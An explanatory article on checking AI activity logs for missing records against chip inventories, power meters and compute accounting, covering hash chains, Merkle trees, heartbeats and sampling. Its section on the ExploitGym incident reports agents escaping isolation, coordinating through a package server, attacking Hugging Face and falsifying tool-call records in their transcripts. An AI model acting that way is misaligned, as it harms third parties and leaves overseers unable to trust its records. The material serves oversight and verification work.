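# Checking AI activity logs for missing records against chip counters, power meters and hardware inventories

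## What an activity log proves and why it is checked against meters

An AI activity log is a running record of which model ran, when, at whose request, and often what it produced. Companies keep such logs for billing and debugging, and regulators, customers or treaty partners may want to use them as evidence. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to a record leave a detectable trace, but it cannot show that every event was logged. To look for missing records, an outside party needs information that doesn't come from the log's author. Inspectors can get some from the hardware by counting the chips, metering their electricity and recording the data that leaves the building. Comparing the log with such measurements is called *reconciliation*. Papers on AI treaties mostly use the term *compute accounting*, where "compute" means computing power and its use.

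Suppose a data center runs AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps. Each time an agent calls the model, the software adds a record to the log and links it cryptographically to the previous record. An auditor checks the whole chain for March and finds that every link is valid. One night that month, however, an engineer started a ten-hour training job on 64 chips by a route that bypassed the logging software. The job never produced a record, so the chain stayed valid without anyone deleting or altering one, but the electricity meter on those racks still measured the power the job used.

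### Integrity, accuracy and completeness

The auditor in this example established *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed the records since the software wrote them. *Accuracy* means that the records were true when written. Someone could log a call to a small model while running a large one, and the log would preserve the false entry unchanged. *Completeness* means that the log contains every event that belongs in it, and this is the property that failed in March.

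Nuclear inspectors have long made a similar distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asks whether a state's declarations are correct and, separately, whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts its framework from the same two questions. It also points out that even if an AI chip could sign a certificate for each job it ran, the verifier would still need assurance that the data center's owner could not delete a certificate or avoid making one.

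The operator runs the data center and writes the log. Many papers call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security. The verifier is the outside party that checks the operator's account, and could be a regulator, a private auditor or another government. Declared work is any computation the operator has logged or reported. All other computation is undeclared, including work that someone forgot to log.

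The entries in an activity log must be checked for accuracy before the log's total can be used to test whether it is complete. An operator who wants to hide 640 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) could pad the log with 640 chip-hours of customer requests that never happened. The log's total would then match the measured total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explicitly assume in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, their analysis of power readings, that the declared computation really ran, because a power meter alone cannot confirm it.

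### From tokens to joules

The log and the meter use different units. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model call is one request, in which the model reads some tokens and writes others. Running a finished model in this way is called *inference*. *Training* is the earlier process of setting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them over a large body of data.

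On the chip, both consist of arithmetic. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a step on numbers stored in the format that computers use for fractions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement could limit either the total number of operations or the number per second.

For a sense of scale, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, credited Nvidia's H100 chip with about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or some 3,640 days of one H100 at that speed. Real chips spend much of their time below it. Utilisation, the share of peak capacity that a workload uses, runs from under 1% to around 90% according to Baker and colleagues. A simple estimate therefore has four factors, which *Near-Term Verification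 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies together:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The engineer's 64 chips would have done about 9 × 10^20 operations in ten hours at an assumed 40% utilisation, which is around 0.3% of the GPT-3 figure.

Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, or joules per second. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. If each of the 64 chips drew 700 watts, the job used about 450 kilowatt-hours. Inferring the number of operations from a meter reading is much harder. Kimpson and colleagues express power as the energy used per operation times the rate of operations, plus overhead, and the energy per operation changes with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, and a meter outside the chip can't measure any of them. The meter reading also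 includes the energy used by every operation the hardware performs, whether or not the workload needed it.

### The balance

With both sides in the same unit, the comparison is a subtraction. In words:

**measured use = declared work + known overhead + residual**

Measured use is the instrument's reading, such as kilowatt-hours at the rack. Declared work is the amount the logged jobs should have used. Overhead is power used for anything other than computing, such as cooling and keeping idle chips on. The residual is what remains of measured use after subtracting declared work and overhead.

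Suppose the meter for the whole cluster read 10,000 kilowatt-hours on the day of the engineer's job, the logged work should have used 7,300, and overhead normally uses 2,200. The remaining 500 is consistent with a hidden job that used 450, but about the same amount would be left over without a hidden job if the verifier had underestimated the logged work's energy use by 7%.

Kimpson and colleagues give the energy version formally:

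$$E = \bar{r}^{\,\text{dec}} C_{\text{dec}} + \bar{r}^{\,\text{cov}} C_{\text{cov}} + E_0$$

Here *E* is the total energy over the period, *C* with the subscript "dec" or "cov" is the number of declared or covert operations, each *r̄* is the average energy per operation for that block of work, and *E*₀ is the overhead. The verifier observes only *E*, and the terms on the right are declared, estimated or unknown. Combining the two equations shows that the residual is the sum of the energy used by any hidden work and the errors in the predicted energy of the declared work, the assumed overhead and the meter reading. Some of these errors can be negative, so the residual may be zero while a hidden job runs. This can happen when an operator runs the declared work on less energy than the verifier expects and uses the difference for the hidden job.

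Nuclear accounting has dealt with the same problem for decades. Its counterpart to the residual is "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount of material recorded in a facility's books and the amount inspectors find there. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's glossary entry on *material unaccounted for*, this difference should be zero where staff handle countable items, and any other value calls for investigation. The entry treats a non-zero value as normal where staff process material in bulk, because measurement is uncertain and processing is messy. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* makes the same point about measurement error and concludes that a loss can be inferred only after further analysis.

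In an AI data center, chips are items with serial numbers, and a missing one needs an explanation, while operations and joules behave like bulk material. A nuclear inspector worries that too little material is present, whereas an AI verifier with a power meter worries that the cluster consumed too much energy.

A large residual is therefore evidence of a gap in the account, but its size does not show whether anyone broke a rule. The missing job might be a forbidden training run or a maintenance test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

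Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers respond to ambiguous findings like this in escalating steps. The verifier first asks for clarification, then runs a focused investigation of the facility, then seeks more intrusive access. In extreme cases it demands that clusters shut down while it investigates, and partial penalties are a last option. In the March example, asking for clarification might be enough if the engineer still has the training script and the resulting weights and the verifier can re-run part of the job.

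### How compute accounting developed

Shavit's paper of March 2023 proposed a scheme for monitoring compliance with rules on large training runs. The scheme has to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which look alike from outside because they use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Firmware on each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, because an operator who knew the moment in advance could swap in weights from a permitted model just before it. The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, detailed enough for a verifier to check that the run would have produced the saved weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock, and inspectors would physically examine a random sample of them.

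Shavit's argument for completeness was partly indirect, in that the operator would help show that no forbidden run had happened by proving which other runs had. It relied on sampling, because a large run uses many chips and the verifier needs to catch only one. By Shavit's estimate, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations among 100,000 chips. For a run the size of GPT-3, the number rises to about 24,000. The scheme does not require the verifier to add up all the work that the chips did. Shavit also accepted that some chips doing non-AI work would need an exemption, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor.

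*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) had already used the phrase "compute accounting" for a less ambitious task, estimating how much computation a customer had used on a particular cluster. Cloud companies already hold much of the data for that estimate, but each has data only on its own machines, and the work a firm runs on its own chips doesn't appear in any cloud company's records.

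*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. The verifier confirms as much of the registry as it can, for example by re-running parts of the declared work. The operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Shavit's figures give a rough idea of how much chip time an operator must account for to rule out an unlogged training run. Ten thousand H100s provide 300,000 chip-days over 30 days. A run of about 10^25 operations needs about 115,000 chip-days at full speed, so an operator who accounts for more than 62% of the total has ruled it out. Ruling out a run as small as GPT-3 requires accounting for almost 99%.

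Scher and Thiergart note that the argument "is often non-trivial". For example, chips commonly discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then compute them again later. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the verifier accepts that excess as normal, an operator who found a way to avoid the repetition would have 5 × 10^24 operations left over for undeclared work, about sixteen times what training GPT-3 took. This problem matters more when the operator claims that the chips were busy with something specific than when it claims that they *could not* have taken part in a large run, for instance because the network links between groups of chips were too slow.

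Scher and Thiergart credited then-unpublished work by Baker and colleagues with progress on this gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) credited the same work with the term itself. That paper described the strictest form of the test, in which verified workloads add up to the entire capacity of the operator's data centers. When Baker and colleagues published in July 2025, they asked only for a "sufficiently high fraction" of the total. They also made explicit that the test compares the sources of compute with its uses.

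### Baker and colleagues' division of the problem

Their larger contribution was to split verification into four tasks:

- **1.A:** check that declared work happened as the operator described it.
- **1.B:** check that the work, so described, complies with the rules.
- **2.A:** check that known clusters did no large-scale undeclared work.
- **2.B:** check that no large undeclared clusters exist.

Reconciliation belongs to 2.A. It depends on 1.A, because an operator could pad the log with fictional work to make it match the meter readings. It can't help with 2.B, since there are no readings from a building without a meter. Tamper-evidence is not one of the four tasks, but it holds the operator to one version of the log while the verifier works on them.

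Baker and colleagues argue that the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheater will pick the easiest task to defeat, though they add that small violations spread over several tasks might add up to a large one. Later work has adopted the same division into tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records a data center's network traffic. The device is meant for tasks 1.A and 2.A, and the paper does not cover finding hidden clusters.

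Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They doubt that power meters and similar sensors could reliably detect small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error. The engineer's use of 64 chips for one night is far below that scale, and a meter would reveal it only if the comparison could detect a discrepancy that small.

### Why count compute

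Baker and colleagues judge the ingredients of AI that an auditor could track by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips do relatively well on both. Algorithms are fairly specific to AI but fit on a storage device. Training datasets also fit on one, and many serve smaller projects too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also favors compute, because it is physical and verifiable controls are easier to place on physical assets than on data or algorithms. Shavit adds that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a place to start counting.

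Supplying electricity takes large power plants and substations, but almost everything else in an economy uses electricity too, and transmission lines make it hard to trace from a plant to all its users. Baker and colleagues therefore propose putting meters inside declared AI clusters, where a power reading can help estimate what the chips did, rather than accounting for a whole country's electricity.

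## How logs miss events and how gaps can be made visible

The links that the March auditor checked come from a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share one. Suppose an agent's log has four entries:

- e₁: at 01:00 the agent calls the model
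- e₂: at 01:02 it queries a database
- e₃: at 01:03 it starts a sub-agent, a second agent that takes over part of the task
- e₄: at 01:09 it calls the model again

The logger hashes each entry together with the hash before it, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

$$h_1 = H(e_1),\quad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2),\quad h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3),\quad h_4 = H(h_3 \,\|\, e_4)$$

This is a *hash chain*. If someone edits the database query in e₂, then h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. Deleting e₂ or swapping it with e₃ has the same effect. An auditor who kept only h₄ can detect any of these changes by recomputing the chain.

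Without that saved copy of h₄, anyone who controls the log can edit e₂ and recompute the hashes from h₂ onward, because the calculation uses no secret. *Truncation*, or cutting entries off the end, is even easier. If e₄ is removed, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain ending in h₃. Designers therefore send the latest hash, or *checkpoint*, to someone outside the operator's control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts its checkpoints on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that third parties can check an agent's log without trusting the operator. Entries newer than the last checkpoint can still be changed.

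### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

Recomputing h₄ takes the whole log, which is awkward when the log has millions of entries or most of them are confidential. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs:

$$a = H(e_1),\quad b = H(e_2),\quad c = H(e_3),\quad d = H(e_4)$$

$$P = H(a \,\|\, b),\quad Q = H(c \,\|\, d),\quad R = H(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The auditor saves R, the *root*. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator hands over e₃ along with d and P. The auditor hashes e₃ to get c, combines c with d to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with R. This *inclusion proof* needs two extra hashes, d and P. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about twenty, because each doubling of the log adds one. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach, who formalised such structures for logging, needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million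 events.

A *consistency proof* shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the auditor saved the root P at 01:02, when the log had two entries. Once the log has four entries, the operator supplies Q, the hash covering the two new entries, and the new root R. The auditor then checks that H(P ‖ Q) equals R. If it does, the two old entries still begin the log, unaltered and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on both kinds of proof and covers billions of certificates. Consistency proofs can also expose an operator who shows two versions of a log to different people, but only if those people compare their roots, since each version is consistent with itself.

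| What happens | Auditor has only the log | Auditor also saved h₄ or R |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits e₂, deletes it or swaps it with e₃ | Visible unless they recompute the later hashes | Visible |
| Someone cuts off e₄ | Invisible | Visible |
| A fifth event never produces an entry | Invisible | Invisible |

### Three points at which a record can go missing

If someone removes a record after *sealing*, meaning after a checkpoint that covers it has left the operator's control, a saved hash or root exposes the removal. A record may also disappear between the event and the next checkpoint because a machine crashed, a buffer overflowed or somebody deleted it. Or the event may never have reached the logger, as with the engineer's training job.

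A logger can lose much of its data before sealing it, even on a machine where nobody is hiding anything. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran seven stress tests on loggers that record system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost 31% to 98% of its log data, depending on the test. Nitro, the logger the paper introduces, lost at most 2.2%.

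Better cryptography cannot help detect an event that never reached the logger. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that an omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoint, so both still verify. If two versions of the March night differed only in whether the engineer's job ran, the logger would receive the same events in both, and the entries, hashes and signatures would be identical. Any check that uses only those must therefore give the same answer for both versions.

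The same paper cites a preprint that tested this with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's *harness*, the software running the agent, kept about itself. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, and an outside log can only record events that pass through the point it monitors. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges this limit and lists completeness as a non-goal.

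### Keys that the logger destroys

Several designs shorten the period in which a record can be lost, or make its absence visible. *Forward-secure* signing addresses the case where an intruder breaks into a machine and then tries to erase the evidence. The logger signs each entry with a new secret key, derives the next key by a one-way calculation, and overwrites the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but can't calculate the earlier keys from it.

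XLog, the signing scheme inside Nitro, keeps a running tag *T* that covers all entries so far:

$$T_i = T_{i-1} \oplus G_{K_i}(M_i)$$

*M* is the log entry, *K* is its one-time key, *G* computes a short authentication code from the two, and ⊕ combines the code with the previous tag bit by bit. The auditor holds the starting secret, so they can recompute every key and check the final tag.

Nitro also saves the running tag to storage periodically, so an auditor who finds a mismatch at the end can work out how much of the log is still good. An older system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, and Zhao and colleagues show that this lets an intruder truncate the log. The intruder can delete everything after entry 500, for example, and present the tag saved at that point as the final one. XLog encrypts the saved tags, again with values that it then overwrites. Zhao and colleagues prove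 that an intruder can pass off an altered log only by breaking the underlying cryptographic functions or guessing a tag. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, so the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹. On their test machine it is 36 times higher, because each of the 36 processor cores keeps its own tag.

They measure overhead as the extra processor time a program uses with logging than without it. QuickLog2's overhead was 16% to 895%. Nitro's was 10 to 25 times lower in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in more ordinary use such as web browsing. Adding XLog to an existing logger didn't achieve these reductions. When Zhao and colleagues added it to eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection, overhead rose about 5.8-fold and data loss about 35-fold.

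XLog's guarantee holds only if the machine was trustworthy until the intruder arrived and the intruder could not read the keys before then. It does not protect entries written after the intrusion. These assumptions are reasonable for a hacked server, but an operator who wants to hide a training job has controlled the machine from the start. For a verifier, forward-secure keys are therefore useful mainly if the signing happens in hardware that the operator can't open.

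Logs also omit some events by design. Nitro records only the 68 kinds of system call that its designers judged critical, and a variant, Nitro-R, drops repeated entries before signing to save work. These choices make sense for investigating break-ins, but a verifier who counted entries to estimate computation would get too low a figure. Because of how the running tag is computed, losing a signed entry when overload fills the buffer causes the same mismatch as deleting one, so an honest operator might have to explain even a 2% loss.

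### Counters, heartbeats and sealed hours

Numbering the records makes some gaps visible without any secret. If they run 41, 42, 44, the auditor can ask for number 43. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for recording the activity of multi-agent systems, with a recorder at each of five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers and hash-chains the events on its own channel, and keeps its signing key in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter.

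This only works for events that receive a number. If an agent acts through a channel without a recorder, the numbering continues without a gap. *HANSARD* lists such channels as a remaining assumption.

An operator who controls the numbering could also restart from an earlier value and write a second version of the log without gaps. A *trusted monotonic counter* prevents this. It is a small piece of protected hardware that only counts upwards and signs each value it issues, so no two records can share a number. *Right to History* describes a related but more ambitious design by Chun and colleagues, Attested Append-Only Memory, which puts an append-only log inside the trusted part of the machine. They studied groups of computers that must agree even when some are faulty or dishonest. Such a group can normally tolerate faults in up to a third of its members, but with the trusted memory it could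 tolerate faults in up to half, with about 4% overhead. Trusted hardware of this kind still records only what the software passes to it.

Numbering also can't reveal records missing from the end of the log, because no later number follows them. To let the verifier tell a logger that has stopped from one with nothing to record, the logger can send *heartbeats*, which are signed, numbered messages sent at regular intervals even when it is idle. If one doesn't arrive, the verifier knows almost at once. Each heartbeat also includes the latest hash, so if they are sent every minute, truncation can remove at most about a minute of records without anyone noticing.

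Network faults also interrupt heartbeats, so the verifier has to tolerate some missed ones. If it tolerates ten minutes a day per chip in a cluster of 10,000 chips, about 1,700 chip-hours could go unlogged each day, more than twice what the engineer's whole job used. But the engineer wouldn't have needed that allowance, because the logger ran normally all night in March and every heartbeat would have arrived on time.

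Another approach is to close the log at fixed intervals. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme for smart devices in which each device sends the hash and time of every entry to a trusted *notary*, perhaps the manufacturer or a regulator. At the end of each hour, the notary builds a hash tree with a place for every possible timestamp and publishes its root. At millisecond resolution, the tree has 3.6 million places, nearly all of them empty. An empty place has a known hash, so the root also fixes when the device logged nothing, and nobody can add a backdated entry later. A verifier using an ordinary Merkle tree could get part of this benefit by having each seal include the number of entries. If an hour's seal records 3,112 entries and the operator later produces 3,111, one is missing.

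The notary can throw away most of the tree afterwards. It keeps about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, however many entries there were, which is enough to locate any later tampering to within a fraction of a second. Koisser and Sadeghi's test server handled around 700,000 entries per second. If 10,000 machines in a data center each logged as one device, the notary would have to keep roughly 58 gigabytes a month, a trivial amount. The scheme needs an honest notary and clocks that agree to within seconds. It doesn't detect jobs for which a device never submits an entry, because the notary still seals that hour's log correctly.

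### Receipts and records made in advance

Koisser and Sadeghi also use the fact that many events involve two parties. When a device interacts with another, it sends the log entry to both the notary and the other party. After the notary has closed the hour, the other party can request a *receipt*, which is an inclusion proof for that entry. If the device's owner later destroys the log, the receipt still proves that the event happened and that the device recorded it. A party that requests a receipt and can't get one learns that the entry never reached the notary, which neither a counter nor a sealed hour would have revealed.

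Receipts depend on another party wanting the record to exist, as a customer who pays for model calls might. A training job that the operator runs for itself has no customer, and two parties who both want to hide an event can agree not to ask for a receipt.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) has the infrastructure store a record of each action before the agent's action can run. The paper claims that this makes the trail complete, because no action runs without a record. The claim holds for actions that pass through the infrastructure that writes the records, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a gateway that no action can bypass as an example of what a guarantee of completeness would need. An engineer with direct access to the machines can probably bypass a gateway built for agents. Writing the record first also creates the opposite error to a missing record, because some records will describe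 actions that then failed.

### Matching an agent's records against other systems

Agents are a fairly favourable case for completeness checks, because most of what an agent does involves some other system that can keep its own record. *HANSARD*'s five recording points suggest where to look for counterparts:

| Entry in the agent's log | Record that should exist elsewhere | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
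| Model call | Request with token counts | The server running the model |
| Tool call | Query, access or transaction record | The tool, or the service behind it |
| Start of a sub-agent | Job start, and a first log entry naming the parent agent | The job scheduler and the sub-agent's recorder |
| Message to another agent | Record of receipt | The recipient's recorder |
| Write to memory | New stored version | The storage system |

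Each pair of logs needs a shared identifier for matching calls, such as a request number that both systems store or a hash of the request. The auditor then checks each log for calls missing from the other. Suppose the agent's log has 212 model calls and the server's has 215. The three extra calls might be automatic retries after a timeout, calls from a sub-agent whose log is missing, or calls by someone using the agent's credentials outside the harness. If a call appears in the agent's log but not the server's, it may have failed before reaching the server, or someone may have invented the entry.

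The model-call pair matters most for compute accounting because a verifier would convert the server's token counts into operations. It is also the pair most likely to have the same owner on both sides, and an operator who runs both the agent and the server can leave an event out of both lists. Stronger evidence comes from matches against systems the operator does not control, such as a customer's bill, an outside website's access log or an independent recording of network traffic. The engineer's training job made no model calls and used no tools, so this comparison would have missed it unless the job scheduler kept a record.

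An auditor also needs a list of the agent's tools to know which outside services should hold matching records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools as useful to investigators, and recommends what developers and deployers should retain.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could reconstruct

In August 2026 investigators carried out a large comparison of this kind. The month before, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI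 models and datasets.

These numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its two investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had two records of the same events: a copy of the agents' main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions.

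The transcripts should contain the action that wrote each message on the board. METR sampled 100 messages and had an AI system search for those actions. The system found the exact action for 93 messages, identified an agent but not the action for six, and could not trace the last one. Given the sample size, the true share of messages with an identifiable action could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it.

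Much of the difference came from ordinary faults in record-keeping. Some transcripts broke off early. Others had gaps because the system had reset the agent's container (its working environment) to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript. Messages on the board survived these resets. One agent reasoned about seeing messages that it did not remember sending, and METR attributed them to a period that a reset had erased. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Agents tried to cause resets deliberately, but METR saw no evidence that they succeeded.

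The same test had earlier revealed a much bigger gap. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR's sample included 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, but METR could match only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, estimated coverage at roughly 30%, and then provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. I doubt anyone could have estimated the size of that gap from the first 285 transcripts alone.

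The message board was also an incomplete record. OpenAI estimated that METR's copy held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents passed through Artifactory. Agents also shared some files through outside services. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running Artifactory, so METR could not fully rule out that messages had been edited after they were posted.

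Some of the entries that did exist were false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of what a tool call did or returned. All the cases METR saw were small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those systems read a different log, but METR guessed that a scoring model would have used transcripts like the ones METR received.

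Two record-keeping practices made matching harder than necessary. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Many research workloads also shared a single Artifactory credential until OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July. When agents share a credential, the server's login records don't show which agent acted.

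OpenAI also distinguishes between the records it stored and those it monitored. Before the incident, its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding use rather than research workloads such as these evaluations. It has since extended that monitoring to training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload that connects a model to tools. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have been enough, however. On 27 June, responders had already linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

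The connection to Hugging Face emerged from comparing its records with OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in, and that its investigation had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same outside account. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

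## Counting chips and chip-hours to set an upper limit

A count of the chips in a building gives the verifier a figure that doesn't depend on the activity log. No chip can exceed its peak rate, so the count caps the computation that the site could have done in a month, whether or not anyone logged it. To calculate the cap, the verifier needs to know how many chips were there, of what model and for how long. An *inventory ledger* records this, with one line per chip. Here are four lines covering three positions in a rack over a 30-day month:

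| Serial number | Model | Location | Events in the month | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | H100 | Rack 12, position 1 | None | 720 |
| 0418 | H100 | Rack 12, position 2 | Three days in repair | 648 |
| 0419 | H100 | Rack 12, position 3 | Removed after day 20 | 480 |
| 5120 | H100 | Rack 12, position 3 | Installed at the start of day 21 | 240 |

The three positions provided 2,088 chip-hours, 72 fewer than the maximum because of the repair. A cautious verifier would still count those 72 hours until the operator showed that the chip had been out of service.

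A ledger written only by the operator has the same weakness as the log, so its entries need to match somebody else's records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each advanced chip. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for it.

Current US export rules provide only part of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, holds export filings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says these filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Only data centers in one BIS authorisation programme must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

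### The ceiling for an example facility

Take a facility with 10,000 chips, each with the H100's rounded peak of 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Thirty days contain 2.592 million seconds, so:

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

The facility also has 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. At 40% utilisation, the chips would do about 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

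The ceiling depends on the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Kimpson and colleagues give the peak rates of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. For 10,000 A100s over the same 30 days, they imply:

| Number format | Peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Ceiling for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on the general-purpose cores | 19.5 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
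| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 156 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit integers | 624 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The highest upper limit is 32 times the lowest for the same chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the H100 a peak twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the example facility could do about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 8-bit.

A verifier who knows only the format of the declared work can therefore set the ceiling too low. If declared 16-bit work fills half the month at full speed, the chips could still do 2.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations in the other half, as many as the 16-bit ceiling for the whole month. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem because the number of hours available doesn't depend on the format.

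An error in the chip count matters less than an error about the format, but it still matters. If the building has 100 chips that the ledger omits, the true ceiling is 1% higher. Those chips provide 72,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10^23 operations at peak, about four-fifths of the operations used to train GPT-3.

Whether 100 unlisted chips matter depends on the limit being enforced. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in several proposed AI agreements. The strictest agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. One hundred unlisted chips couldn't reach the first limit within the month, but they could just reach the second at 40% utilisation.

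### Assigning every chip-hour

The ceiling is only the most computing the chips could have done. To narrow it, the operator assigns each chip-hour to a declared job, to idle time or to repair. Suppose the example facility's ledger for the month assigns 5.6 million chip-hours to one training run, 1 million to customer requests, 400,000 to idle time and 100,000 to repair. The remaining 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the total, are unexplained. At peak speed, they would be enough for 3.6 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. A 640-chip-hour job like the engineer's would be under 0.01% of the month's total.

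A ledger that adds up to exactly 7.2 million chip-hours doesn't prove that the logs are complete either, because an operator could enter a hidden job as idle time. The verifier needs separate evidence for each category, and can compare idle hours with power readings and repair hours with the records of whoever did the repair.

For declared jobs, Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many chip-hours the work should have needed:

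$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The declared operations exclude repeated calculations. Suppose the training run took 8 × 10^24 operations. A chip at the example facility can do 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 5.6 million chip-hours, which matches the ledger. At 50%, it needs only 4.4 million, which leaves another 1.1 million unexplained, or 15% of the month's chip-hours.

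Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain spare chip-hours by running a job more efficiently than expected. But an honest operator with slower software would then appear to be hiding work. They suggest basing the assumption on what operators can achieve in practice, and possibly helping operators reach that level. In this example, an uncertainty of ten percentage points in utilisation leaves about fifteen times as many chip-hours unexplained as a 1% error in the chip count.

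### Checking the chip count

Inspectors could read the serial number of every chip, but a random sample is much cheaper. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the procedure, which it credits to Shavit. Inspectors name a random set of identifiers from the operator's list, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is there. If *k* of the *n* listed chips are missing and the inspectors check *m*, the chance that their sample includes at least one missing chip is:

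$$P = 1 - \binom{n-k}{m} \bigg/ \binom{n}{m}$$

At the example facility, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 missing chips. The chance falls to 26% if ten are missing and 3% if one is. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives this formula for audits in general and also concludes that random checks catch widespread manipulation well but can easily miss a handful of bad items.

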